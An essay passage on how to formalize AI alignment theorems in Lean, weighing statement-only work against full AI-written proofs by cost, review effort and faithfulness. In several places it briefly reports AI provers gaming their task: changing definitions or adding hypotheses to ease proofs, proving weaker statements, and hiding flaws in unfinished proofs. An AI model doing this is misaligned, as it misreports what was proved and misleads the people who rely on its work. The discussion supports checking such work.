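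A false axiom lets Lean prove anything, so no theorem that uses this one can be trusted. If users could not replace the default, the claim would be an easy theorem that needs no dataset, because comparing real numbers is always complete and transitive. `#print axioms` would show whether a given theorem depends on the axiom, but not the problems with continuity, deference or safety, which are in the definitions.

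### Assumptions outside the list of axioms

An author can also assume a conclusion without declaring any axiom, by putting it into a structure:

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
structure SafePolicy where
  policy : State → Action
  safe   : ∀ s, ¬ Catastrophic s (policy s)

theorem safePolicy_is_safe (π : SafePolicy) :
    ∀ s, ¬ Catastrophic s (π.policy s) := π.safe
```

The proof is complete, and its list of axioms is clean. But to apply the theorem to a real policy, the user must first prove that the policy is safe. *From Axioms to Algorithms* does something similar with safe exploration. It describes `safety_guarantee` as a theorem, but the listing defines `safety_guarantee` as a field the user has to fill.

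Structures like this have legitimate uses, because they let an author continue past a result that nobody has formalized yet. But readers may mistake the assumption for a proven result, so formal-mathfin records what each entry leaves out. It reports 19 "reduced cores" in its introduction but 20 in its section on limitations. The larger figure fits the total of 804, because another 18 entries restate lemmas from other libraries.

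Of the 20 reduced cores, 11 assume a structure that already contains the textbook conclusion. These include the entries for the reflection principle and the law of the iterated logarithm for Brownian motion. Three more assume some other unproved result, and the remaining six prove only special cases. One of the six covers an option on two assets only when the assets are uncorrelated. A build-time check confirms that the library theorems the entries cite use only the standard axioms, but it cannot detect when an entry assumes its conclusion, relies on another unproved result, or proves only a special case.

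Work on commitments between AI agents is more explicit about such assumptions. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* includes an automatic test that checks the list of axioms for each of its 56 declarations and fails if it finds an unexpected axiom or a leftover `sorry`. The paper separately identifies where the argument relies on trust in something outside the proof.

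*Lean-Verified Handshake* also shows how to test an assumption of this kind. It concerns games in which both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates risks a loss if the other does not. Its result depends on an oracle that reports truthfully what each agent has committed to. The formalization defines truthfulness explicitly, then gives one oracle that satisfies the definition and one that does not. These examples show that the assumption can be met and that it rules out some oracles.

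The same pair of tests would have exposed two of the errors in the expected utility paper. Every preference satisfies `safety`, so no one could have found one that violates it. No one could have found a preference that satisfies the continuity axiom and ranks a car above a bicycle, either.

### The proof on paper, the model and the software

Even if the definitions are right, the proof in Lean may not be the one in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean proof does not match what the paper says. Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

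The difference hardly matters to someone who only needs the theorem to be true, but it does to someone who wants to learn from the argument, for example to find out why a dishonest debater loses and whether the same idea would work in another protocol. The kernel has checked the Lean proof, but the explanation people read may still contain errors. LeanTrail compares the statements in a paper with those in a repository, so it would not catch a difference between two proofs of the same statement.

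A theorem also describes a model of AI systems, and Lean cannot check how well the model fits real ones. The debate theorem assumes that both players can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate real systems' ability. They also leave open whether debate still works when human judgement is wrong on some questions, since the theorem takes people's average answer as the standard of correctness. If most raters share a mistaken belief about what counts as a flawed study, the honest player under this standard is the one who predicts their mistaken answer. A weaker assumption about the players or the judges would require a new theorem.

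The last gap is between the formal protocol and the software that people run. An AI system asked to verify a complicated program may simplify it first and prove only the simplified version correct, even if the bugs were in the parts it removed. Running the original program and the Lean version on the same inputs can reveal such differences. Writing the software in Lean from the start avoids the translation, but Lean's compiler could still have bugs, and people would still have to decide whether the specification describes the behaviour they want.

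## What statements and proofs cost

To formalize a theorem, someone has to write the definitions and the statement, an expert has to review them, a person or an AI system has to prove the theorem, and someone has to keep the file working as Lean and Mathlib change.

| Part | Does statement-only work pay for it? | Has AI lowered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and statement | Yes, in full | The drafting, yes; deciding what the definitions should be, much less |
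| Expert review | Yes, in full | Only a little |
| Proof | No, apart from test lemmas | Yes, greatly, where Mathlib has the background theory |
| Upkeep | Yes, but it is smaller | Probably, though figures are scarce |

### Definitions and statements

*Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a May 2026 blog post from the University of Washington's PLSE group, describes how a student with little experience of proof assistants used Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize a paper. Six of the paper's eight theorems concern double rounding, where rounding a number twice can give a different answer from rounding it once. For example, 1.49 rounds to 1.5 and then to 2, but it rounds directly to 1.

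Claude drafted the basic definitions and proved the first few theorems in less than an hour. Later it found a counterexample to a lemma, and the student realized that the paper had not fully defined one of its rounding rules. The student and a coauthor settled on a new definition, but a second counterexample showed that a theorem needed another hypothesis. The first draft was quick, but people who knew the subject still had to decide what the definition should be, and they learned of the problem only because a proof had failed.

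The work that definitions take also depends on what earlier projects have built. *ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, which AI agents wrote under Garg's supervision. By 11 June 2026 it contained complete formalizations of 11 papers and partial ones of three more. The file for Gale and Shapley's classic paper on stable matching has only 388 lines, because most of what it needs is in a shared module of 3,418 lines on matching markets. A paper on ride-hailing prices took 142,131 lines, many of them for probability over continuous quantities. These counts include proofs, but definitions follow the same pattern. Formalizing the first theorem about logical inductors would require defining `Trader`, `Exploits` and everything they depend on, and the second theorem could reuse those definitions.

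Firsching and colleagues report that people wrote the early entries in Formal Conjectures entirely by hand, but that most of the recent submissions use AI tools.

### Expert review

In Garg's library, human review has fallen far behind proof. His 14 papers contain 293 definitions and theorem statements for a person to compare with the Lean versions. People had reviewed 10 of the 293 by June 2026, and Garg calls human review the "key bottleneck". An AI system had reviewed all 293 and found 290 matches, two mismatches and one uncertain case. The same system wrote the Lean code, so it may have misread some statements the same way both times.

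At 15 minutes each, reviewing the other 283 statements would take one person about 71 hours, or nine working days. That is manageable for 14 papers, but few people can do the work. Garg hasn't written any Lean, and he says he could not easily tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling was right. Thompson sampling is a standard way to choose among uncertain options. It draws one set of values at random from your beliefs and picks the option that is best under those values. If an expert on the subject cannot confirm such a definition without learning Lean, much of the work remains even when drafting the statements takes little effort.

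A full proof requires the same review as a statement alone, and sometimes a second one because the statement can change during the proof. When Claude got stuck on the rounding theorems, it added hypotheses to some of the statements, and the student discovered this only by double-checking its work. Comparator and similar tools can rule out such changes if the author settles the statement beforehand, but in this project the statement also had to change for legitimate reasons.

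### The proof of a single statement

AlphaProof Nexus typically cost a few hundred dollars per problem in its 2026 runs on open problems, according to Aarhus University. That figure presumably excludes the time that Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician at the university, spent choosing suitable problems and validating solutions. The cost per solved problem may also be higher. If each of the 353 Erdős statements cost $300 to attempt, the total comes to nearly $12,000 for each of the nine that the system settled.

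Statements with known solutions are cheaper to prove. Firsching and colleagues report that a development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66 of the set of 100 non-open statements from Formal Conjectures, at a cost of up to $100 per problem. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) matched that score on 30 October 2026 with a limit of $25 per problem, apparently using the same underlying model in a simpler system. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, a limit of less than $9 per problem was enough to match it. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 64 at $4.89 per problem.

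This fall came partly from better models and partly from better engineering. The system gives the model quick feedback from Lean and reuses earlier text as cached input, which providers charge less for. Such engineering can matter a lot. For one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, an earlier system had a budget of $1,000 and a workflow that divided the proof among several agents. Moalla and colleagues solved it for $81.52 with one model and no such workflow. Prices for a single statement may well keep falling, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a theorem that needs hundreds of new lemmas.

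### The proof of a whole paper

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a system that formalizes research papers. One AI agent turns the paper into a skeleton of Lean statements with placeholder proofs. Another compares the main theorems with the paper before anyone spends money on proving them. Further agents then prove the lemmas in parallel, starting with those that depend on nothing unproved, and a repair agent fixes any faulty statements they report. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported three complete runs on papers about Erdős problems:

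| Run | Main theorems | Lemmas and theorems proved | Agents' active time | Cost at GPT-5.5 list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational sums | 4 | 111 | 21 hours | $257 |
| Problem 1196 | 1 | 44 | 16 hours | $189 |
| Problems 164 and 1217 | 2 | 103 | 71 hours | $624 |

The total is $1,070, or about $4 for each lemma or theorem. It excludes the researchers' work on the system and an earlier version's failed attempt at the first paper. That version ran for about 12 days and produced 12,910 lines with 26 placeholders, but proved none of the four main theorems. Its repair agent could not see the paper's proof, so it invented intermediate results that did not lead to a proof.

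A proof's length on paper is a poor guide to the work of formalizing it. For problem 1217, about 62 lines of prose became roughly 84 definitions and lemmas in Lean. One step, described in the paper as "a routine calculation", required about 14 lemmas by itself. A short appeal to standard theory in a proof about logical inductors could expand in the same way.

Missing theory can stop a proof, however much money is spent on it. Zhang and colleagues also tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which relies on algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The system represented a number field, one of the central objects, by a dummy record with placeholder values. The file compiled, but later steps needed an actual number field, so the run stalled.

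The three unfinished papers in Garg's library had similar trouble. Two need results from computational complexity, and the third needs a general library for the Laplace principle, which estimates integrals dominated by their largest exponential term. Garg's agents still wrote Lean versions of all 90 statements in these papers, and the AI judge accepted every one, so the missing libraries held up only the proofs. This is encouraging for statement-only work in alignment theory, which also lacks complexity libraries, although a statement about polynomial time still needs at least a definition of polynomial time.

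Garg puts the token cost of the project at about $16,416 up to 5 June 2026, when it had 13 papers in public and about five more in progress. This is roughly $900 per paper if all 18 count equally. OpenAI gave him a subscription that normally costs $200 a month, so he did not pay this amount. One paper used a little less than a week's allowance on that subscription. He also watched the agents and intervened when they got stuck. In one case, an agent wrote long proofs to avoid dividing by zero because it missed that the paper's assumptions already ruled this out.

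The rounding paper gives a better idea of how much human time proofs take. After half a workday, Claude had written nearly 2,000 lines of Lean and proved four of the eight theorems as stated. Getting all eight took the student nearly two workdays, more than 5,000 lines, and over a third of a week's token allowance. Claude spent most of that time uncovering problems in the paper's definitions and imprecise statements. The student mostly told it to keep going, which was still "surprisingly exhausting" by the end. Larger projects can need more guidance. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a result in mathematical physics for which one mathematician guided an AI agent over ten days.

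### Fermat's Last Theorem and the human projects before it

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the largest of these projects, in which dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and the agents produced about six billion output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement, though they sometimes commented on priorities. The agents usually checked whether each intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

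Anthropic gives no price, and the agents used an internal model with no public price, so the following estimate is very rough. At $30 per million output tokens, the GPT-5.5 price in the LeanMarathon runs, six billion tokens would cost $180,000. Input would add to this, and output made up only about an eighth of the bill in Garg's project. On a smaller budget, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

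Comparably ambitious human projects took years. Hales's team spent 12 years on the Kepler conjecture, and the Imperial College London team that began work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 also expected to need years. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023) reviews ALEXANDRIA, a project that formalized results by several leading mathematicians. The team succeeded with everything it attempted, but the review still concludes that the effort of formalizing articles "remains high".

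The eleven days for the Fermat proof exclude earlier work that the agents relied on. They built on Mathlib, followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and adapted 106 files from earlier Fermat projects. An alignment theorem would have much less existing work to draw on.

### Upkeep

Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and a proof can break when someone renames a lemma or removes a command. A statement-only file has fewer lines that can break. Firsching and colleagues keep long proofs out of Formal Conjectures partly so that the repository stays maintainable.

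Statements still need upkeep. An update to Mathlib can change what a statement means without stopping it from compiling. A full proof will often fail after such a change, which alerts the author, but a placeholder will still compile. Test lemmas provide some of the same protection with much less work. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures also had to change how the repository marks unknown answers, partly so that Comparator and similar tools could handle the statements more easily.

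Keeping a file on a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib postpones the work of updating it. Firsching and colleagues publish frozen copies of their problem sets so that results stay comparable, and correct errors only in later editions. But combining two files requires compatible versions. Reservoir's page for Garg's library, now called *AppliedModelingLib*, lists Lean 4.30.0-rc2, although Lean had reached 4.33.1 by September.

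An old version of Lean can also contain a serious bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers fixed it in 4.34.0-rc1. Anyone who relies on an older proof should recheck it with a corrected version or an independent checker, though the bug doesn't mean that older proofs are wrong. Anthropic used two external checkers for its Fermat proof.

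A proof that AI writes quickly can still be hard to maintain. The Fermat proof does not yet meet Mathlib's standards, and nobody will want to repair its 13 million lines by hand. In the rounding project, Claude often used deprecated Lean commands and had to replace them later. AI agents should be good at such repairs because Lean reports exactly where a file fails, but projects rarely publish what the repairs cost.

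### A break-even calculation

Suppose that an author has a reviewed statement and wants to know whether to pay for a full proof as a check on it. Let *e* be the chance that the statement is wrong, *e*′ the chance that it is still wrong after a full proof, *r* the cost of discovering the error late, and *p* the cost of the proof. The proof pays for itself if

(*e* − *e*′)*r* > *p*.

This example uses *e* = 0.14, the share of unfaithful statements in the audit of Formal Conjectures, and assumes that *e*′ = 0.03 and *r* = 50 working days. A team could lose that much time by building on the statement for ten weeks before noticing the mistake. The expected saving is 0.11 × 50 = 5.5 days, so an AI proof that needs one day of human review would save time overall, but a proof that takes a person 30 days would not.

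With these error rates, the 30-day proof pays only if a late error costs more than about 273 days. The AI proof pays if it costs more than about nine. Other assumptions change the saving a great deal:

| Assumption | *e* | *e*′ | *r* in days | Saving in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.14 | 0.03 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Tests have already caught most errors | 0.05 | 0.03 | 50 | 1.0 |
| The proof misses most errors | 0.14 | 0.10 | 50 | 2.0 |
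| Little work depends on the statement | 0.14 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.55 |
| A long research programme depends on it | 0.14 | 0.03 | 300 | 33 |

The value of *e*′ is the weakest of these assumptions. Only four of the audit's 14 unfaithful statements were unprovable as written, so attempting proofs was certain to expose only those four. If it had exposed no others, *e*′ would have been 0.10 and the saving 2 days, as in the third row. Seven of the other ten were at least as hard as intended and might have done little harm in practice, but leaving them out of both *e* and *e*′ does not change the difference between the two.

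The value also depends on who writes the proof. Someone who works on a theorem for 30 days keeps thinking about its definitions and may notice an error that never blocks the proof. If an AI agent writes the proof and a person only checks that Lean accepted it, nobody has had the same chance to notice such an error. An AI proof may therefore have a much lower *p* but a higher *e*′.

One day of review is also optimistic. The rounding paper took nearly two workdays of a person's attention. If we also assume that a researcher's day costs $500, the tokens for the most expensive LeanMarathon run add the equivalent of about 1.2 days. The total of about 3.2 days is less than the saving of 5.5 days but more than the saving of 2 days. For a theorem of this size, the decision can therefore depend on how many errors the proof would catch, even if the tokens were free.

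### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is the value of knowing that the theorem is true. It counts a proof only as a test of the statement, but a faithful statement can still be false. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a theorem's paper proof contains an undetected fatal error, and that relying on a false theorem would waste 200 days. Finding the error in time would then save another 10 days on average, nearly twice the original saving. An open conjecture has no paper proof, so a proof is valuable mostly because it settles whether the conjecture is true.

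That 5 percent figure is invented, and published errors can often be fixed. In the paper on irrational sums, Zhang and colleagues' system found a real gap, where the proof used a lower bound for a sequence at a point where the bound could fail. The system fixed this by weakening a lemma. Garg reports several minor mistakes and unstated assumptions in the papers he formalized, none of them fatal, including a bound that seems to be off by a factor of 2.

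The formula also assumes that the attempt succeeds. If the attempt has only a 50% chance of producing a proof and the author learns nothing from a failure, the expected saving in the starting case falls from 5.5 to 2.75 days, while the effort required stays the same. Authors do learn from some failures, as with the rounding counterexamples, so the real saving is between these two figures.

In the largest LeanMarathon run, changes to statements forced the system to discard 12 finished proofs and prove the results again. An author who starts proving while the definitions are still changing may incur much of *p* more than once. Delaying the proof also has a drawback, because *r* grows with every result that someone builds on the statement.

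Finally, the formula compares a full proof with doing nothing, although quicker checks are available. Suppose one day of writing test lemmas would lower *e* from 0.14 to 0.08. With *r* = 50, that day saves 3 days. A full proof afterwards would save only another 2.5 days. The AI proof takes 3.2 days, so as a check on the statement alone it would no longer save more time than it takes, as it did in the starting case.

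## Choosing between a statement and a full proof for a given theorem

Nobody has measured the error rates for alignment theorems that the break-even calculation needs, so an author has to decide from what is known in advance, such as whether the definitions are new and how much other work depends on the result. Several people have argued publicly about this choice, and the provers of 2026 provide a test of some of their arguments.

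### Definitions and questions without proofs of known theorems

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a LessWrong post from shortly after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, makes the plainest case for formalizing only statements. It predicted that models would write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months and estimated that theorists had two or three months to prepare. It argued that they should agree on formal definitions in every field that theoretical alignment touches and that each researcher should have 100 to 1,000 questions ready, while proofs of known theorems could wait. The post also said that every new theoretical result must be formally verified, because the models of the time tended to hide the flaws in proofs they could not finish.

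The poster, an undergraduate, spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that it lacked most of the objects that would appear in the questions, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria. The project of adding them soon grew too large for one person, and the winter break ended.

Some of that gap has since closed. *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, a library of finite game theory, contains a proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. It also covers multi-agent influence diagrams, which are probabilistic networks with extra nodes for decisions and payoffs. Complexity theory still has little coverage. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to work on open problems from a public repository. The repository is a question bank of sorts, though he states the problems in ordinary mathematical prose.

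Provers of the strength the post described arrived in 2026, not when it predicted, and its argument about saving time is now weak. It recommended preparing definitions in advance so that nobody would waste weeks writing them once the provers arrived, but AI agents can now draft definitions in hours, as Mayer's did for Kosoy's question about zipline programs. The better reason to agree on definitions early is that nobody can then adjust them to suit a proof.

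The advice to skip proving known theorems is harder to defend, because their proofs are the best test of new definitions. Skipping that test made sense in early 2025, when it could have taken a person months, but it often takes far less time now.

### Short statements and long proofs

In a proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, a mathematician with some experience of Lean offered to formalize existing work in AI safety, possibly including logical induction and Kosoy's research. The mathematician would write every definition and statement without AI and leave most of the proofs to AI. Each result would come with notes on any differences from the source, a short article containing only definitions and statements, a Lean file with placeholders and test lemmas, and settings for Comparator, the tool that checks a finished proof against the original statement.

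The smallest version of the project would have cost $7,000 for two months, with $3,000 a month for salary and $200 for AI. Nearly all of that would have gone to the person writing the statements. The proposal had no bids by July 2026.

It gives two reasons for not letting AI write or edit the statements. First, it reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Second, there are good tools for checking proofs, but none as robust for checking whether a statement is faithful. Comparator now deals with an agent that alters a trusted file, but it can't help if the agent wrote that file in the first place, so the second reason still holds.

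The proposal adds that human-written statements help when they are short compared with their proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem is the extreme case, with a one-line statement and a 13-million-line proof. For an alignment theorem, a fair comparison counts every new definition as part of the statement. By that measure, the convergence theorem for logical inductors does poorly, because it needs a long chain of definitions and has a short proof. But the same definitions serve dozens of other theorems, so an author should compare the whole set of definitions with all the proofs that will use them.

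The plan would leave some definitions blank if other theorems in the file specified their meaning. This is risky because it works only for an object that a few properties determine completely, and the class of polynomial-time traders is not such an object.

### Doubts about formalizing at all

The proposal acknowledges that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, a post by a developer with four years' experience of proof assistants, argues that the gap between the world and a specification does more harm than the gap between the specification and the software, and that specification languages cannot express what people care about. In the comments, the developer adds that most work in a young field happens in its unstated assumptions, that formalization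 begins only once someone has written those down, and that "formal methods do not second guess assumptions."

Better provers don't help answer this question, and they make it easier to prove theorems about the wrong thing. The quoted sentence is also correct about the kernel, but less true of the people doing the work. The student who tried to formalize the double-rounding paper discovered that one of the rounding rules had no complete definition.

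Another commenter suggested a table with alignment approaches as rows and their assumptions as columns, so that people could see progress as weaker assumptions replaced stronger ones. A formal statement provides one row of such a table, because a Lean proof cannot use a hypothesis that the statement omits. The list of assumptions is tentative until a proof shows that they imply the conclusion.

The post also describes an alien who sends a one-gigabyte proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and says that such a file would not oblige anyone to believe the theorem. Something similar happened in November 2026 with Alpöge's proof, which comes to about a gigabyte at 60 characters a line, though people could at least read its short statement in Mathlib. The warning has more force for alignment theorems, because their definitions would be new and few people could judge them. The developer adds in the comments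 that checking a file doesn't teach anyone why the theorem is true, a separate loss that the warning leaves out.

Timing matters for someone who has already decided to formalize a theorem, because a full proof won't be useful for long if researchers are likely to replace a definition it depends on next year.

### People fix the statement, AI completes the proof

In 2026, several groups adopted a staged approach that falls between these positions. Miranda (2026) states the principle in *Asking the Right Question*: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question."

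*LeanFlow* (2026) implements this in software. Its agent maps each passage of a source document to a planned declaration, then drafts the declarations in Lean with placeholders for the proofs. A check compares the statements with the source, and any that fail are redrafted before proof search starts. After that, the prover may write proofs and add helper lemmas, but it may not change the statements or add an axiom.

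Freezing has a drawback, because some errors in statements are discovered only when a proof fails. In the workflow described in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), a prover that finds a faulty statement cannot repair it, and the claim returns to an earlier stage for correction and another review. This seems the right design, though nobody has yet tested the workflow from end to end.

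*A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture* (2026) used a similar division of labour on a much larger theorem, which classifies three-dimensional spaces. One AI agent wrote the code, another reviewed it, and automatic checks confirmed that the statements stayed the same. The team chose the writing agent from five models by how fast each produced text, which is reasonable when the kernel will reject any invalid proof. The human authors remained responsible for the statements.

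In the most instructive example, which is smaller, *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formalized the core of rate–distortion theory, which concerns how few bits per symbol a compressed file needs if its users tolerate some error. Suppose a source emits 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The penalty, or distortion, is 2 for reading a 0 as a 1 and 3 for reading a 1 as a 0. A decoder that always answers 1 needs no data and has an average distortion of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. For lower average distortions, the theorem gives a minimum rate in bits per symbol, above which every rate is achievable and below which none is.

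Yan and colleagues first wrote the definitions and the main statement, with a placeholder for the proof. They compared the hypotheses, quantifiers and conclusion with the textbook mathematics before having AI complete the proof. The completed proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

A mistake still got through for a while. The team also wanted a theorem about compressing at exactly the minimum rate, and there the AI used a weaker notion of "achievable":

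| Notion | Requirement on the rates of the codes | Rates of 1 + 1/*n* when the limit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Every code stays within the limit | Not allowed |
| Asymptotic | The rates stay within the limit in the long run | Allowed |

If a channel carries exactly one bit per symbol, a code with a rate of 1 + 1/*n* exceeds its capacity, however long the messages are. The weaker theorem was true, and Lean accepted its proof. The team noticed the difference when they reviewed the statement, and then proved the stronger version. Two passages of the paper's prose still describe the weaker one. Levine gives an invented example of the same failure, in which a deployed proving tool returns a correct proof of a weaker result than the mathematician wanted.

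Reviewing the main theorem before the proof is not enough, because authors add statements while writing the proof, and each one needs the same check.

Yan and colleagues also complain that other AI-written proofs in information theory are hard to reuse. They say one is too long for anyone to read line by line, and that when a new result needs similar arguments, current models usually write another long proof from scratch. They tried to make their own development easier to reuse. For example, the step that picks a codeword from a random list works with any criterion for a good match, not only the one their theorem needs.

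This complaint matters when a later result adapts the theorem's argument, because that requires clean intermediate lemmas, and someone has to ask for them and check that they are general enough. If the later result only cites the theorem, it can rely on an unreadable proof.

### A decision procedure

The following questions are in the order in which an author can usefully ask them.

1. *Is the theorem open or proved?* If it is open, write the statement and its test lemmas, then give it to provers. The remaining questions help to decide how much to spend.
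2. *Are the definitions still changing?* If so, postpone the main proof. Prove test lemmas and perhaps one small theorem, whose proof will be cheap to redo.
3. *Are the definitions new or standard?* A placeholder is fairly safe behind standard definitions from Mathlib. New ones should support at least one substantial proof before anyone relies on them.
4. *Could the statement be vacuous?* If it says that everything of a certain kind has some property, find out whether anyone has constructed a thing of that kind in Lean. If not, do that first.
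5. *Do other results depend on it?* The more that do, the more a late error costs. If they will reuse the argument as well as the conclusion, budget for a readable proof.
6. *Is the statement, with all its new definitions, short compared with the proof?* If it is, spend human time on the statement and let AI write the proof. If it isn't, the kernel spares readers little work, and the proof is mainly useful as a test of the definitions.
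7. *Can a current prover finish it?* Make an attempt with a fixed budget, with the statement locked.

Published scores do not settle the last question. Axiom Prover had solved 264 problems on Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization by September 2026, but lean-eval's *Problems* explains that the benchmark's problems mostly need only definitions that Mathlib already has. Attempting a proof in the actual file is more informative than any leaderboard, and it takes little enough effort to be worth doing even when the other answers favour stopping at the statement.

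If the definitions are still changing, that should outweigh every other consideration unless the proof is very easy. The next most important question is whether the theorem is vacuous, because a vacuous theorem is worthless even with a full proof. The remaining answers mostly affect how much effort to spend. The table applies the procedure to four cases.

| | Existence of logical inductors | Provability induction | A regret bound in infra-Bayesianism | A bounded version of Löb's theorem |
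|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or proved? | Proved | Proved | Proved | Open |
| Definitions changing? | No, if polynomial time stays out | Yes, for polynomial time | Yes | Hardly |
| New or standard? | New | New | New, on standard foundations | Mostly standard |
| Possibly vacuous? | No | Yes, without existence | Yes | No, but possibly trivial |
| Do others depend on it? | Nearly every property | A few | Few so far | Thresholds for cooperation |
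| Short compared with its proof? | Yes | Only if it shares its definitions | Probably not | Probably |
| Can a prover finish it? | Plausibly | Yes, with some hypotheses | In part | Unknown |
| Verdict | Full proof | Proof from stated hypotheses | Statement, tests and one small proof | Statement and repeated attempts |

### Existence of logical inductors

The author should complete this proof, starting with the version for any computable list of traders. Without it, the property theorems could all be vacuously true. The proof's construction also tests nearly every clause of the definition, and if the author plans to formalize the rest of the paper, an error found late would take a lot of work to fix.

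The statement is favourably short compared with the proof. In simplified form, the definitions take around 50 lines, and a person can check them in an afternoon or two. The proof could easily need hundreds of lemmas, but AI now does this kind of work well when the background theory exists. The proof also needs a fixed-point theorem. The game theory library would be a good place to look for one, since standard proofs that Nash equilibria exist use one too.

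Computability is the least certain part. Garrabrant and colleagues present an algorithm, so the Lean proof must show that the whole market-making procedure is computable, including its search for suitable prices. This could take more lines than the argument about traders. If a prover gets stuck there, the author can first prove a weaker theorem, that prices satisfying the condition on traders exist, without showing that they are computable.

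Leaving out polynomial time keeps the definitions stable, and the paper's own version can follow once a good library for running times exists.

### A property of logical inductors

Provability induction is the best property to formalize next, because it rules out criteria that are too loose. But it depends on polynomial-time computability, so a full proof written now might need rewriting once the libraries improve.

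A placeholder is not the only alternative. As with convergence, the author can prove the theorem for any class that contains the trader its proof uses:

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
theorem provability_induction (C : Set Trader) (φ : ℕ → Sentence)
    (hC : ∀ ε > 0, patientBuyer φ ε ∈ C)
    (hφ : ∀ n, ∃ m, φ n ∈ D m)
    (hw : ∀ n, ∃ w, Plausible w (D n))
    (hP : LogicalInductor C P D) :
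    Tendsto (fun n => P n (φ n)) atTop (𝓝 1)
```

The trader `patientBuyer φ ε` buys a share of the day's theorem if it costs less than 1 − ε, then waits until the process has proved that theorem before buying again. If the price is low on infinitely many days, the trader gains at least about ε each time and never risks more than a dollar, so it exploits the market. (The real definition smooths the decision to buy, because orders must depend continuously on prices.)

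This conditional theorem still tests the criterion. Its proof would fail under the wrong definition that forbids any value below zero, because the patient buyer's first purchase takes its value below zero in any world where the purchased theorem is false. The conditional theorem assumes `hC`, the hypothesis that the patient buyer runs in polynomial time when the sequence can be written out efficiently, and leaves the proof of `hC` for later.

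For most of the paper's other properties, a statement with a placeholder for the proof is enough until a later result uses them. A prover may be able to prove some of them for a few dollars, and there is no reason to leave those proofs out. But the tenth proof about the same definitions will probably reveal fewer errors in them than the first two did.

### A regret bound in infra-Bayesianism

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* discusses known regret bounds for *supra-MDPs*, which are decision problems where the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in a credal set. Regret compares a policy's worst-case loss with the smallest worst-case loss that any policy could guarantee.

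For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines. Machine A fails with a probability between 20 and 40 percent, and machine B with a probability between 30 and 35 percent. An agent that knows these ranges can guarantee a failure rate of at most 35 percent by choosing B. An agent that always chooses A risks a rate of 40 percent, so its regret is 0.05 failures per round, or 50 over 1,000 rounds. A regret bound limits the regret of an agent that has to learn the ranges.

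The order of the quantifiers decides whether such a bound means anything:

```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation; H is a set of hypotheses
useful  : ∃ C, ∀ T, ∃ π, ∀ h ∈ H, regret π h T ≤ C * √T
trivial : ∃ C, ∀ T, ∀ h ∈ H, ∃ π, regret π h T ≤ C * √T
```

In the useful version, one policy must do well under every hypothesis. In the trivial version, the policy can depend on the hypothesis, so it can be the best policy for that hypothesis and have no regret. Another mistake is to let *C* depend on the number of rounds *T*. If each round's loss is between 0 and 1, total regret is never more than *T*, and *C* = √*T* satisfies the bound whatever the agent does. A prover would complete a proof of either statement, and the main clue to the mistake would be that the proof was unexpectedly short.

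Regret bounds also have many hypotheses about the state space, the losses and the set of possible environments. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) covers a similar field, where theorems have many assumptions and libraries contain little of the background. It audits the origin of each hypothesis by automatically detecting changes and judging whether the statement still matches its source. An author could do a simple version by hand, noting beside each hypothesis where it appears in the original text.

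The full proof is better left for later because the definitions come in several versions. The sequence covers both finite time horizons and infinite ones with discounted losses, and credal sets are only its simplest setting, so a long proof about one version may have to be redone for another. A sensible start would be to write the statement for finitely many states, add the machine example as a test lemma, and prove one small theorem about the same objects. A good candidate is the correctness of the sequence's algorithm for computing an optimal policy over a finite horizon. The proof would use the definitions of policy, credal set and worst-case loss, but not the definition of learning.

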